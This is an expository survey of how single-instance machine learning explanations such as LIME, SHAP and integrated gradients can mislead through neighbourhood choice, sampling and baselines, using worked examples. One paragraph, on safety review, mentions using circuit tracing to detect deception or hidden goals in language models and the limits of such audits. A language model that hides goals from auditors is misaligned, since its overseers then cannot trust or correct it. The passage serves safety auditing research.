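# Reliability of single-instance explanations of machine learning models

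## What a single-instance explanation is and how it can mislead

A single-instance explanation, or local explanation, is an account of why a machine learning model gave a particular output for one input. A bank might send one to an applicant it has refused, and an engineer might compute one to find out why a spam filter discarded a legitimate email. These explanations can be accurate and useful, but they can also mislead, often in ways a reader cannot detect from the explanation alone.

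A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. Training adjusts those settings on past cases until the function's outputs match the known answers reasonably well. The function takes in features, which are measured properties of a case, such as an applicant's income and debts, the words of an email, or the pixels of a photograph. It returns a prediction, such as the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, which a bank can turn into a yes or a no using a cut-off. If the function is a short linear formula, anyone can read off how much each feature counts. A neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees has no such short description, so researchers compute explanations of it after training. These are called post-hoc explanations.

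A global explanation describes how a model behaves across the whole range of data, for instance that income is on average the most influential feature. A local explanation covers one prediction. The two can differ without either being wrong. For an applicant with a very high income and a recent bankruptcy, a somewhat higher or lower income may not change the prediction, and a good local explanation would put the bankruptcy first. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced a local explanation method, makes the point that a globally important feature may not matter locally, and vice versa.

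### The main kinds of explanation

The LIME method fits a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single input. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the doctor sees a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

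Attribution methods give each feature a number for its share in, or effect on, one output. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players, averaging how much the output changes when a feature's real value replaces a stand-in. Gradient methods are simpler and measure how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in each feature.

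An anchor is a condition under which a model's prediction almost always stays the same. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the idea, describes a search for the shortest such condition. If the anchor is "education no higher than high school", the model gives the same answer for nearly everyone who meets that condition, whatever their other features.

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who is told that the bank refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and would have granted it if their income had been £45,000. Several such statements can be true of the same refusal.

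Circuits belong to a different tradition, which examines a network's internals instead of probing it from outside. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Between the mention of Dallas and the answer "Austin", they found internal activity they labelled "Texas". When they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through "Texas".

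All of these methods discard most of the information about a model. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares a post-hoc explanation to a statistic such as the mean. Both reduce a large object to a few numbers, and both are useful only if those numbers answer a question somebody has. On the paper's account, counterfactuals and anchors meet this standard, because "What would need to change?" is a clear question and the answer clearly applies to only one case. Attribution methods do worse. They are all meant to show which features were important, but they give very different answers, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

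### Context dependence, overfitting and incomplete information

Context dependence means that an explanation changes with the neighbourhood, baseline, wording or surrounding data, though the question appears to stay the same. A baseline is the reference input, or set of inputs, with which a method compares the case being explained. Suppose someone asks why a cup of coffee costs five pounds. The reason may be the rent on a corner site if the comparison is with the café next door, but it is mostly wages if the comparison is with coffee made at home. Both answers are correct, but a listener who hears only "the rent" without the comparison has learned less than it seems.

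Every attribution method depends on such choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed the main families and traced their disagreements to a few decisions that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to compare with, and which nearby inputs count as local. They cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation.) They argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually makes no sense until the assumptions are fixed. That seems right, but it makes whoever publishes the explanation responsible for those assumptions. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, ask authors to describe the neighbourhood,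 choose a baseline with a clear meaning in the domain, and show how the conclusions change under other baselines.

Overfitting is a different fault. An explanation overfits when it agrees closely with the sample or input used to build it but not with fresh samples or similar inputs. LIME can overfit because it builds its explanation from randomly altered copies of the input, and a different set of copies can produce a different list of features. A circuit can overfit to one prompt, reproducing the model's answer to a sentence but failing when that sentence is reworded.

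An explanation can still be incomplete after both of those problems are solved. Suppose two clubs turn away the same man, and both doormen truthfully tell him "no trainers". One club would admit anybody in proper shoes, but the other would also require a membership card, so the man still doesn't know which club would admit him once he has changed his shoes. Similarly, two models can share the prediction and the explanation for one input but behave differently on others. Calculating the same explanation more carefully would not help, because the missing facts concern other inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a formal test of whether an explanation narrows down the model's possible behaviour any further than the prediction alone.

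### When the model has overfitted

An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training data, so it does well on those data and badly on new cases. A faithful explanation of such a model will list these patterns because the model uses them, and readers can easily blame the explanation for what is actually the model's fault.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) describes a boosted ensemble of decision trees trained on 20 features of random noise to predict a target that was also random noise. The best possible model would have predicted the average every time, but the ensemble had little training data and fitted chance patterns in it. SHAP values, averaged over many cases, showed which features the ensemble relied on. Permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error on fresh data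 grows when one feature is shuffled, showed that every feature was irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the model did rely on some features even though none of them helped it predict the target.

Repeating the explanation helps to tell the two faults apart. If an engineer keeps the model fixed, draws new random samples for the explanation method, and gets a different list of features, the explanation has probably fitted its own sample. If the list stays the same while the model fails on new cases, the fault is more likely in the model, and the explanation has helped to find it. However, users who have only the explanation to go on always risk mistaking the noise features for facts about disease or credit risk.

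### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Stability is the degree to which it stays the same under small changes that should not matter. Plausibility is how convincing a human reader finds it. The literature uses such terms loosely. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that the property called robustness in one paper may be called stability, or even fidelity, in another. The distinctions matter more than the names because an explanation can have any of these properties without the others.

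A bank could attach the same sentence to every refusal, such as "Your income and existing debts decided this case." This explanation is stable, since no change to an application alters it, and most applicants would find it plausible. But it carries no information about the model, because the bank could give the same explanation even if it made its decisions at random.

Stability alone is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful, and a faithful explanation may be unstable. If a model applies quite different rules to applicants aged 24 and 25, correct explanations for two otherwise nearly identical applicants of those ages will differ. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, stress that instability can come from the explanation method's random sampling or from abrupt changes in the model itself. Only the instability caused by sampling is worth removing.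 Stability and faithfulness can also improve together. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) reports theoretical and experimental results in which the right amount of smoothing increased both.

Plausibility is the property of an explanation most likely to mislead. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes systems in which a separate component, trained on justifications that people wrote, writes a justification for the model's decision. The text will sound reasonable, but nothing ties it to how the model reached its decision. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such a justification, and mistakes the justification for the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because an unconvincing one would at least have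 made the judge suspicious.

Explanations can help people make better decisions without being sound. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their performance would improve, even though every highlight would misstate what drove the model's decision.

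The opposite case, a faithful but implausible explanation, arises whenever a model relies on something odd. Many metrics compare explanations with what people already believe about the task, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that this prior knowledge is independent of the model. An accurate explanation of a strange model will get a low score on such metrics. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as relative to a user's knowledge and biases, so the same explanation could satisfy a patient and puzzle a specialist. A plausible explanation may also be unstable. A method that points to income on one run and debts on the next gives an acceptable answer each time.

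Researchers cannot directly observe a model's "reasoning" and compare it with an explanation, so they measure faithfulness with indirect tests. In one test, called erasure, they delete the words an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes. Another test measures how often a surrogate gives the same output as the model. A third uses stability as a stand-in for faithfulness, treating an explanation method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. This test assumes that a model reaches similar answers by similar routes, which may not hold for a model with an abrupt internal boundary. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should stop asking whether a method is faithful, since critics can nearly always find a counterexample, and should ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or region of inputs. Six years later,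 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models. A claim of faithfulness is therefore hard to assess without knowing which test was used.

### What people want explanations for

Single-instance explanations have the best record in debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages about religion, accuracy fell to 57.3%. A cleaned version of the classifier scored lower on the original test,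 at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy alone would have picked the worse classifier. People with no training in machine learning could improve the poor classifier by marking words for removal. It became much better after three rounds, each done by different people and taking an average of 3.6 minutes per person.

For this purpose, an explanation only has to suggest something worth checking. The engineer can check it by removing the words and retraining the model, and a false alarm does little harm.

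A closely related use of explanations is to find irrelevant cues that a model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue; afterwards 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment was small, and snow is easy to recognise in a picture. Although one faithful explanation that highlights snow is enough reason to suspect the model, ten without snow do not show that it ignores the background, because it may use the background in other pictures.

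People affected by a decision have other needs. Wachter and colleagues list three: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. An applicant who intends to change something needs a short list of factors with no false entries, because it is expensive to pay off a debt that makes no difference to the result. Subhash and colleagues contrast this applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions, who can discard false leads using knowledge of the field and would rather have too many than miss a real one.

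*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that contesting a decision already made depends on background conditions such as legal safeguards, as well as on the explanation. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that an explanation can also suggest a fault in the model without showing that the contested decision was wrong. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chances. That is contrary to common sense and suggests that the model is wrong about some similar applicants, but this applicant might still be a poor risk. They argue that counterfactuals and anchors have the same limitation, even when the reader's intuitions about lending are correct. Someone who wants a decision overturned needs evidence about that decision, for instance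 that the bank recorded the wrong income.

Safety review is perhaps the most demanding use of an explanation, because the reviewer worries most about what the explanation leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues hope that tracing a language model's internal steps will help auditors find deception or hidden goals that the model's answers do not reveal. But their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They saw a significant chance that the method would miss the computation that mattered for safety. They wrote that an audit that found nothing would be only modest evidence against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

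## LIME: how the chosen neighbourhood and sample change the explanation

When a bank uses LIME to explain a refused loan, two settings control how far the altered applications may differ from the real one and how many of them are made. Software usually sets both by default, but changing either one can change which features the explanation lists and even the signs of their weights.

### How LIME builds an explanation

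Ribeiro and colleagues first rewrite the input in terms a person can read, as a string of ones and zeros. For a text, each digit records whether a particular word is present. For a photograph, each digit stands for a patch of similar pixels, which LIME can leave alone or grey out. LIME then takes four steps:

1. Make a number of altered copies of the input. For a text, LIME picks at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
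2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear formula with at most K features to the outputs, using those weights.

In symbols, the explanation of the input x is the simple model g that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the complex model and G is a family of simple ones, in this case linear formulas. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to infinity for any formula with more than K features. L is the weighted squared error over the altered copies:

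L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

In this sum, z is an altered copy, z′ is its string of ones and zeros, and D measures distance. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. Searching every combination of K features would take too long, so LIME selects K features with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks most coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

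In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. It took about ten minutes to explain one from Inception, a large image network, so users of slow models had good reason to make fewer copies.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME cannot explain some model behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches cannot reveal why, because the sepia is everywhere. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. But they described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights samples by their closeness to the input.

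### The size of the neighbourhood

Suppose a model has one feature and computes f(x) = x³ − x, and someone wants an explanation at x = 0. The gradient there is −1, so a small increase in x lowers the output. Now fit a straight line, without weights, to outputs sampled evenly between −h and h. The least-squares slope is the average of x·f(x) divided by the average of x². Over this range x² averages h²/3 and x⁴ averages h⁴/5, which gives

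slope = (h⁴/5 − h²/3) ÷ (h²/3) = 3h²/5 − 1

At h = 1 the slope is −0.4, so the feature appears to lower the output. At h = 2 the slope is +1.4, so the feature appears to raise it. At h ≈ 1.29 the slope is zero, and the feature appears to have no effect.

None of these slopes is wrong. Between −2 and 2 the output rises from −6 to 6 despite a dip in the middle, which is useful to know for someone interested in large changes. But the explanation "x: +1.4" does not include the range it describes, and the quality of the fit does not reveal the problem either. R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the line accounts for, is 0.70 at h = 1 and 0.64 at h = 2.

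A neighbourhood can be too small to give a useful explanation. A forest of decision trees has a flat output between its thresholds, so a very small neighbourhood would usually give every feature a slope of zero. An explanation for an applicant who could raise their income by £5,000 also needs a neighbourhood wide enough to include that change.

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021), which introduced a set of tests called LEAF, describes LIME's default settings for tabular data. LIME makes copies of the original instance by adding random noise to each feature, scaled to that feature's spread in the training data, and sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With many features, nearly all the copies lie at about the same distance from the original. For 100 independent features on a common scale, about two-thirds of the copies get weights within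 30% of the typical weight. The weighting then does little to favour close copies, and the "local" explanation covers roughly the whole range of the noise.

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) tried two neighbourhood widths for LIME on German credit data with 1,000 applicants and 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the applicants and explained its predictions for the rest, first using the median distance between applicants as the width and then half that distance. A fifth of the LIME coefficients changed sign. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since coefficients near zero change sign easily and the experiment included no repeat runs at the same width. Still, both widths are defensible, and an applicant could not tell which one the bank had used.

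A neighbourhood can also include inputs on both sides of a switch in the model's behaviour. Amoukou and Brunel built a model with six independent features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The model adds the first two features when the sixth is zero or below, and the third and fourth when the sixth is above zero, so only one of these pairs matters for any given input. But if the neighbourhood covers both sides equally, the best linear fit gives all four features a slope of 0.5, because the model uses each one for half the inputs. In 50 runs with LIME's default settings, only 53% of the features it ranked in the top two, excluding the sixth, belonged to the right pair. A global method that gave every input the same ranking scored 50%.

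### Fitting the sample instead of the model

Too few copies cause a different problem. Suppose a model's outputs near the input jump about so erratically that they behave like independent noise. No feature has a dependable effect, so a good explanation would give every feature a weight near zero. Now fit an unweighted linear formula, with p features and a constant, to n of these outputs. Once the constant has absorbed the average, the outputs can vary in n − 1 independent directions, and the formula can match p of them exactly. Noise favours no direction, so on average

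expected R² = p/(n − 1)

When there is no linear pattern to find, a linear formula with 10 features fitted to 21 perturbed copies of the instance has an expected R² of 0.5, so it seems to account for half of the variation in the model's output. With 5,001 copies, the expected R² is 0.002.

If the features are normally distributed, the formula fitted to 21 copies has about twice the expected squared error on new copies that a user would get by always predicting the average output.

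LIME's weighting and feature selection can make the overfitting worse than in this calculation. When a few copies have most of the weight, the fit behaves as if n were smaller. The lasso also picks the features that best match this sample, so five features chosen from 100 will match more of the noise than five fixed in advance.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed estimating an explanation's faithfulness on the copies used to fit it, and showing users the result. Reusing the copies does little harm when there are thousands of them. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) compared the error on the copies used for fitting with the error on fresh copies, for LIME and two methods of their own, on 16 datasets with 5,000 copies and at most five features per explanation. The average errors ranged up to 0.23, but those on fitting and fresh copies never differed by more than 0.005. With only a few dozen copies,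 the estimate could be badly wrong. The better check is to make new copies in the same way, run the model on them, and measure the explanation's error without refitting it.

That check detects overfitting but does not show whether the neighbourhood suits the question. In the cubic example, a line fitted over the range from −2 to 2 would also score about 0.64 on fresh copies.

### Tests of repeatability

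Another way to look for random error is to run LIME again on the same input. In the LEAF experiments, LIME explained each of 100 inputs 50 times, for four datasets with 10 to 279 features and six types of classifier. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* scores each pair of runs by the Jaccard index of the features they selected, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Explanations were least repeatable for neural networks and support vector machines, whose boundaries between classes can curve sharply. On the dataset with 10 features, LIME was highly repeatable mainly for linear and logistic classifiers, which can largely be interpreted without a surrogate, and for explanations that listed more features.

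One of the paper's examples is a random forest that used personality traits to predict whether a person frequently consumed caffeine. For one person it gave a probability of 0.72. Even with 5,000 copies, LIME did not choose the same four features every time, and its formula's prediction differed from the forest's by 0.22 on average. On local fidelity, the agreement between formula and model across the neighbourhood, LIME scored 0.76 out of 1 and SHAP scored 0.38. According to the paper, this test may favour LIME because it used LIME's own kind of neighbourhood.

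Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, measured the overlap between top-five feature lists from runs limited to 500 model queries each. They explained 50 inputs from each dataset. On four tabular datasets, LIME's average Jaccard index was between 0.65 and 0.77. Two lists of five that share four features score 0.67, so a typical pair of runs differed by about one feature, and an applicant who receives only one list cannot tell which feature that is.

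More copies would make the results more consistent between runs, but not necessarily more useful. Random error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of copies. In the cubic example with h = 2, the standard deviation of the slope between runs is about 0.13 with 100 copies and 0.013 with 10,000. The larger runs therefore all give a slope close to +1.4, which has the wrong sign for a small change. Similarly, the estimates for the switching model's four features would all move closer to 0.5. More sampling can't remove these errors because they come from the neighbourhood and the use of a straight line.

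### Uncertainty estimates and chosen perturbations

Bayesian versions of LIME attach a range of plausible values to each feature's weight. Chugh and colleagues set out the calculation behind one of them, BayesLIME, which Slack and colleagues published in 2021. It assumes that the model's output for a copy z is a linear formula plus noise:

y = zᵀφ + ε

Here φ holds the feature weights, and the noise ε has a larger variance for distant copies. The method starts from a prior, an assumption that the weights are probably near zero, and updates it with the outputs. The width of the resulting ranges depends on the matrix

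V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹

where Z lists the copies, W holds their closeness weights, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the prior. Extra copies shrink V, so the ranges narrow as the sample grows.

This range helps in deciding whether to make more copies. If the range for "existing debts" includes zero, a bank should probably not cite debts as a reason yet. But the calculation treats curvature in the model as noise that more data will average out. With 10,000 copies in the cubic example, it would give a range a few hundredths wide around +1.4, which excludes both zero and the true gradient of −1. A narrow range means only that another run with the same settings would probably give a similar answer.

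BayLIME, also from 2021, uses a prior on the feature weights to make explanations more consistent between runs, so part of any resulting agreement comes from the prior and not from the model. When Chugh and colleagues strengthened the prior in their own method, their measure of certainty rose steadily without any extra queries. But the consistency of the explanations improved up to a point and then fell on three of the four tabular datasets.

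Their method, EAGLE, is designed to get more information from each query. It starts with 10 random copies, then repeatedly draws a pool of 1,000 candidates and adds the 10 with the highest values of πₓ(z)·zᵀVz. This value is highest for copies that are close to the original and would greatly reduce uncertainty about the feature weights. BayesLIME also chooses its copies, but it doesn't take their closeness into account. The table gives the average overlap between top-five lists after 500 queries.

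| Data | LIME | BayLIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German Credit | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Adult Income (census) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

EAGLE's gain is clear on three of the four datasets. On ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.83, while GLIME, a variant of LIME that draws its copies close to the original from the start, scored 0.92. But GLIME was less repeatable than plain LIME on every other dataset in the comparison.

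EAGLE is slow, taking about 8.2 seconds per explanation on COMPAS, compared with 0.11 seconds for LIME. The comparison gives both methods the same number of queries, not the same amount of time, so it supports EAGLE most strongly when queries are slow or expensive. With a fast model, a user could use those eight seconds to query many ordinary copies instead.

EAGLE is a good way to reduce random error, but it cannot show that a linear formula was the wrong choice. The matrix V contains the positions of the copies but none of the model's outputs, so the selection rule would choose the same way whether the model was linear, curved or discontinuous. The proof that EAGLE needs relatively few queries also assumes a linear model with noise.

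### A guarantee for linear explanations

Koriche and colleagues developed an alternative to LIME called probabilistic linear explanations. They convert the features into yes-or-no conditions, such as "income at least 65,000", and look for a linear formula that uses at most k of them. Unlike LIME's formula, it must exactly reproduce the model's output for the explained input. In their example, a customer pays 8% interest because a short credit history adds 11 points and a low debt ratio subtracts 3.

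Their neighbourhood comes from flipping each condition at random, at a rate controlled by a locality setting, here written λ. Each condition flips half the time at λ = 0 and about 27% of the time at λ = 1.

They distinguish fidelity error from relevance error. Fidelity error is the average squared gap between the formula's output and the model's across the neighbourhood, divided by four. Relevance error concerns only the inputs to which the formula gives the same value as it gives the original input. For a classifier, it is the share of those inputs that receive the opposite decision. Someone given a reason for a refusal would presumably care more about relevance error, because it measures how often the reason fails for other people to whom it seems to apply.

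Minimising relevance error exactly is computationally intractable for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise fidelity error, and prove that relevance error can be at most (1 + e^−λ)^k times as large. For five conditions and λ = 1, that factor is 4.8. They then work out how many copies are enough for the error on the sample to stand in for the error on the whole neighbourhood:

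n ≥ (k + 1)⁴/(4ε²) · (16 ln(2d) + ln(2/δ))

d is the number of conditions available, ε is the permitted sampling error and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With five conditions out of 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires about 2.9 million copies. Even with that many copies it is weak, because at λ = 1 the factor of 4.8 raises the permitted error from 0.1 to 0.48. A formula that fitted its sample perfectly could still have a relevance error of nearly one half.

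Far fewer copies were enough in practice. Relevance error levelled off at about 1,000 copies on two of the four datasets tested, and at about 5,000 on the other two. The guarantee requires so many more because it has to hold for the worst possible model and every permitted formula at once. The remaining error came from describing a neural network with five coefficients.

Koriche and colleagues tested LIME on 160 tasks, ten for each of 16 datasets, and its formula failed to match the model's own output in all of them. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, the formula was far enough off to imply the opposite decision. LIME often had a lower fidelity error than the new methods, since it did not have to match the output exactly. But its relevance error was higher on 15 datasets and tied on the other, and was typically about 1.3 times theirs. Extra data did not help LIME much. On all four datasets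 in the sample-size test, the new methods did better with 100 copies than LIME did with 100,000.

Methods designed to control relevance error unsurprisingly did best on that measure, but their error was not always low. On Nomao, one of the harder datasets, their explanations had a relevance error of about 0.23, compared with 0.41 for LIME. This means that nearly a quarter of the inputs that matched their explanations received the opposite decision.

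The user must still choose λ. When Koriche and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1.75, relevance error on the Adult census data fell to about a third. The explanation became more reliable partly because it covered a smaller neighbourhood, so a published error rate means little unless the value of λ is reported with it.

### Explaining regions instead of points

A neighbourhood of fixed width can include inputs on both sides of a change in the model's behaviour, but the data may help locate such changes. Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO, which starts with a dataset of inputs and outputs. For each feature, it trains a model without that feature and records the resulting loss of accuracy in each case's prediction. It then groups cases with similar patterns of losses. To explain a new case, it finds the nearest group and reports that group's average loss for each feature.

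On the switching model described earlier, R-LOCO put the right features in the top two 97% of the time, compared with 53% for LIME. On a harder model, in which features multiplied one another, R-LOCO's rate fell to 67% and LIME's to 44%. When the researchers supplied the correct groups, R-LOCO's rate rose to 94%, so most of the difficulty was in finding the groups. If a group mixes cases from different regions, the explanation's error grows with the share of misplaced cases.

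R-LOCO cannot detect some changes in a feature's effect. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model whose output is X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. Leaving out either feature produces a change of the same size in both regions, so R-LOCO cannot separate them, even though X₂ has opposite effects there. Recording the direction of each change as well as its size solves this case.

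The rankings were tested on real data by setting the top-ranked features to zero and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes dataset. On California house prices, it did best for the top three features, but another regional method did slightly better after that.

This approach gives an individual less detail. R-LOCO measures how much each feature matters but not whether it helped or hurt, and everyone in a group gets the same values. A refused applicant would learn that income matters a great deal for people like them, but not whether their own income was too low.

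## SHAP and integrated gradients: how the comparison data change the explanation

SHAP and integrated gradients explain the difference between a model's output for one input and its output for a baseline, so their explanations depend on the baseline, much as LIME's depend on which altered copies of the input it uses. For example, a bank using the same model may report different reasons for refusing an applicant depending on whether it compares them with everyone who applied or only with people it accepted.

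### How SHAP divides up a prediction

To share out a prediction among the features, as if they were players in a game, SHAP needs a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from the baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that several versions of the method share one value function:

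v(S) = E[f(x_S, R_rest)] − E[f(R)]

Here R is an input drawn at random from the baseline. The features in S keep their values from the explained input x, and the other features take theirs from R. If the baseline is a single input, no averaging is needed.

Now suppose the features join one at a time, each switching from its baseline value to its real one. A feature's contribution is the change in v when it joins, which can depend on the features that joined before it. The Shapley value averages this contribution over every possible order:

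φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ], summing over every set S that leaves out j

p is the number of features, and the fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature j. Twenty features have over a million possible sets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample. There is also a conditional version of SHAP, which fills the gaps only with values that fit the known features. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

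### Integrated gradients, completeness and linearity

Integrated gradients suits neural networks, whose slopes are cheap to compute. It moves in a straight line from a baseline b to the input x, averages the slope for each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For a photograph, the baseline is often an all-black image.

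Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, concentrate on two properties that these methods share. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output for the baseline. (Integrated gradients needs a reasonably smooth model for this.) Linearity applies when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Each feature then gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together the two properties fix the answer for any such model:

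φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Rⱼ)]

Because of completeness, changing the baseline changes the total that the attributions add up to. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), for example, integrated gradients with a mean baseline explains why one forecast differs from the forecast for the average climate state.

### One prediction, several baselines

The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), switching one feature to 1 leaves the output at 0, and switching the other then raises it to 1. SHAP credits this increase to the feature switched second and averages over the two possible orders, so each feature gets 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the same result. The slope for x₁ is x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages 0.5.

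With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature does not change at all. It gets 0 and the second feature gets 1.

Merrick and Taly use the same function for an invented removal firm that hires only men who are good at lifting. Here x₁ is 1 for men and x₂ is 1 for good lifters. The table explains the firm's decision to hire a man who lifts well.

| Baseline | Being male | Lifting well |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who lifts poorly, (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
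| A man who lifts poorly, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| All four combinations equally | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| The firm's applicants: 10% (0, 0), 40% (1, 0), 50% (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The firm rejects every woman, but with its own applicants as the baseline, being male gets an attribution of only 0.05, because nine in ten of those applicants are men. Someone checking the firm for discrimination could therefore take sex to be a minor factor.

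The same thing can happen with real data. Merrick and Taly trained a model of default risk on loans from Lending Club, an American lender. The model gave one high-income applicant a score of 0.28, which was high enough for a refusal. When they explained this score by comparing the applicant with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, while the contributions of credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each rounded to zero. When they used only accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, credit score and income contributed 0.02 each and debt-to-income ratio contributed 0.03. The comparison with accepted applicants is probably closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

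Some baselines are unsuitable. For a census model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, Merrick and Taly tried a baseline that draws each feature's value uniformly at random from its whole range. Almost everyone in this baseline had capital gains, although over 90% of the people in the data had none. As a result, when the model gave a low score to one person without capital gains, that feature accounted for nearly all of the explanation, with an attribution of −0.79.

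*FRInGe* (2026) lists several methods that average over many baselines to make the result less dependent on any one of them. However, averaging can hide large attributions because positive and negative values cancel out. For example, Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 rentals from a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of day had an average attribution of only 3, although it had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

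The average also needs a large sample. With 100 baseline inputs, the 95% confidence interval for the attribution to hour of day ran from −36 to 15. With the full test set, it narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1. At the time, the official software for one common version of SHAP warned users who supplied more than 100 baseline inputs. A user who followed that warning here could have reported an explanation that mostly reflected which inputs were sampled.

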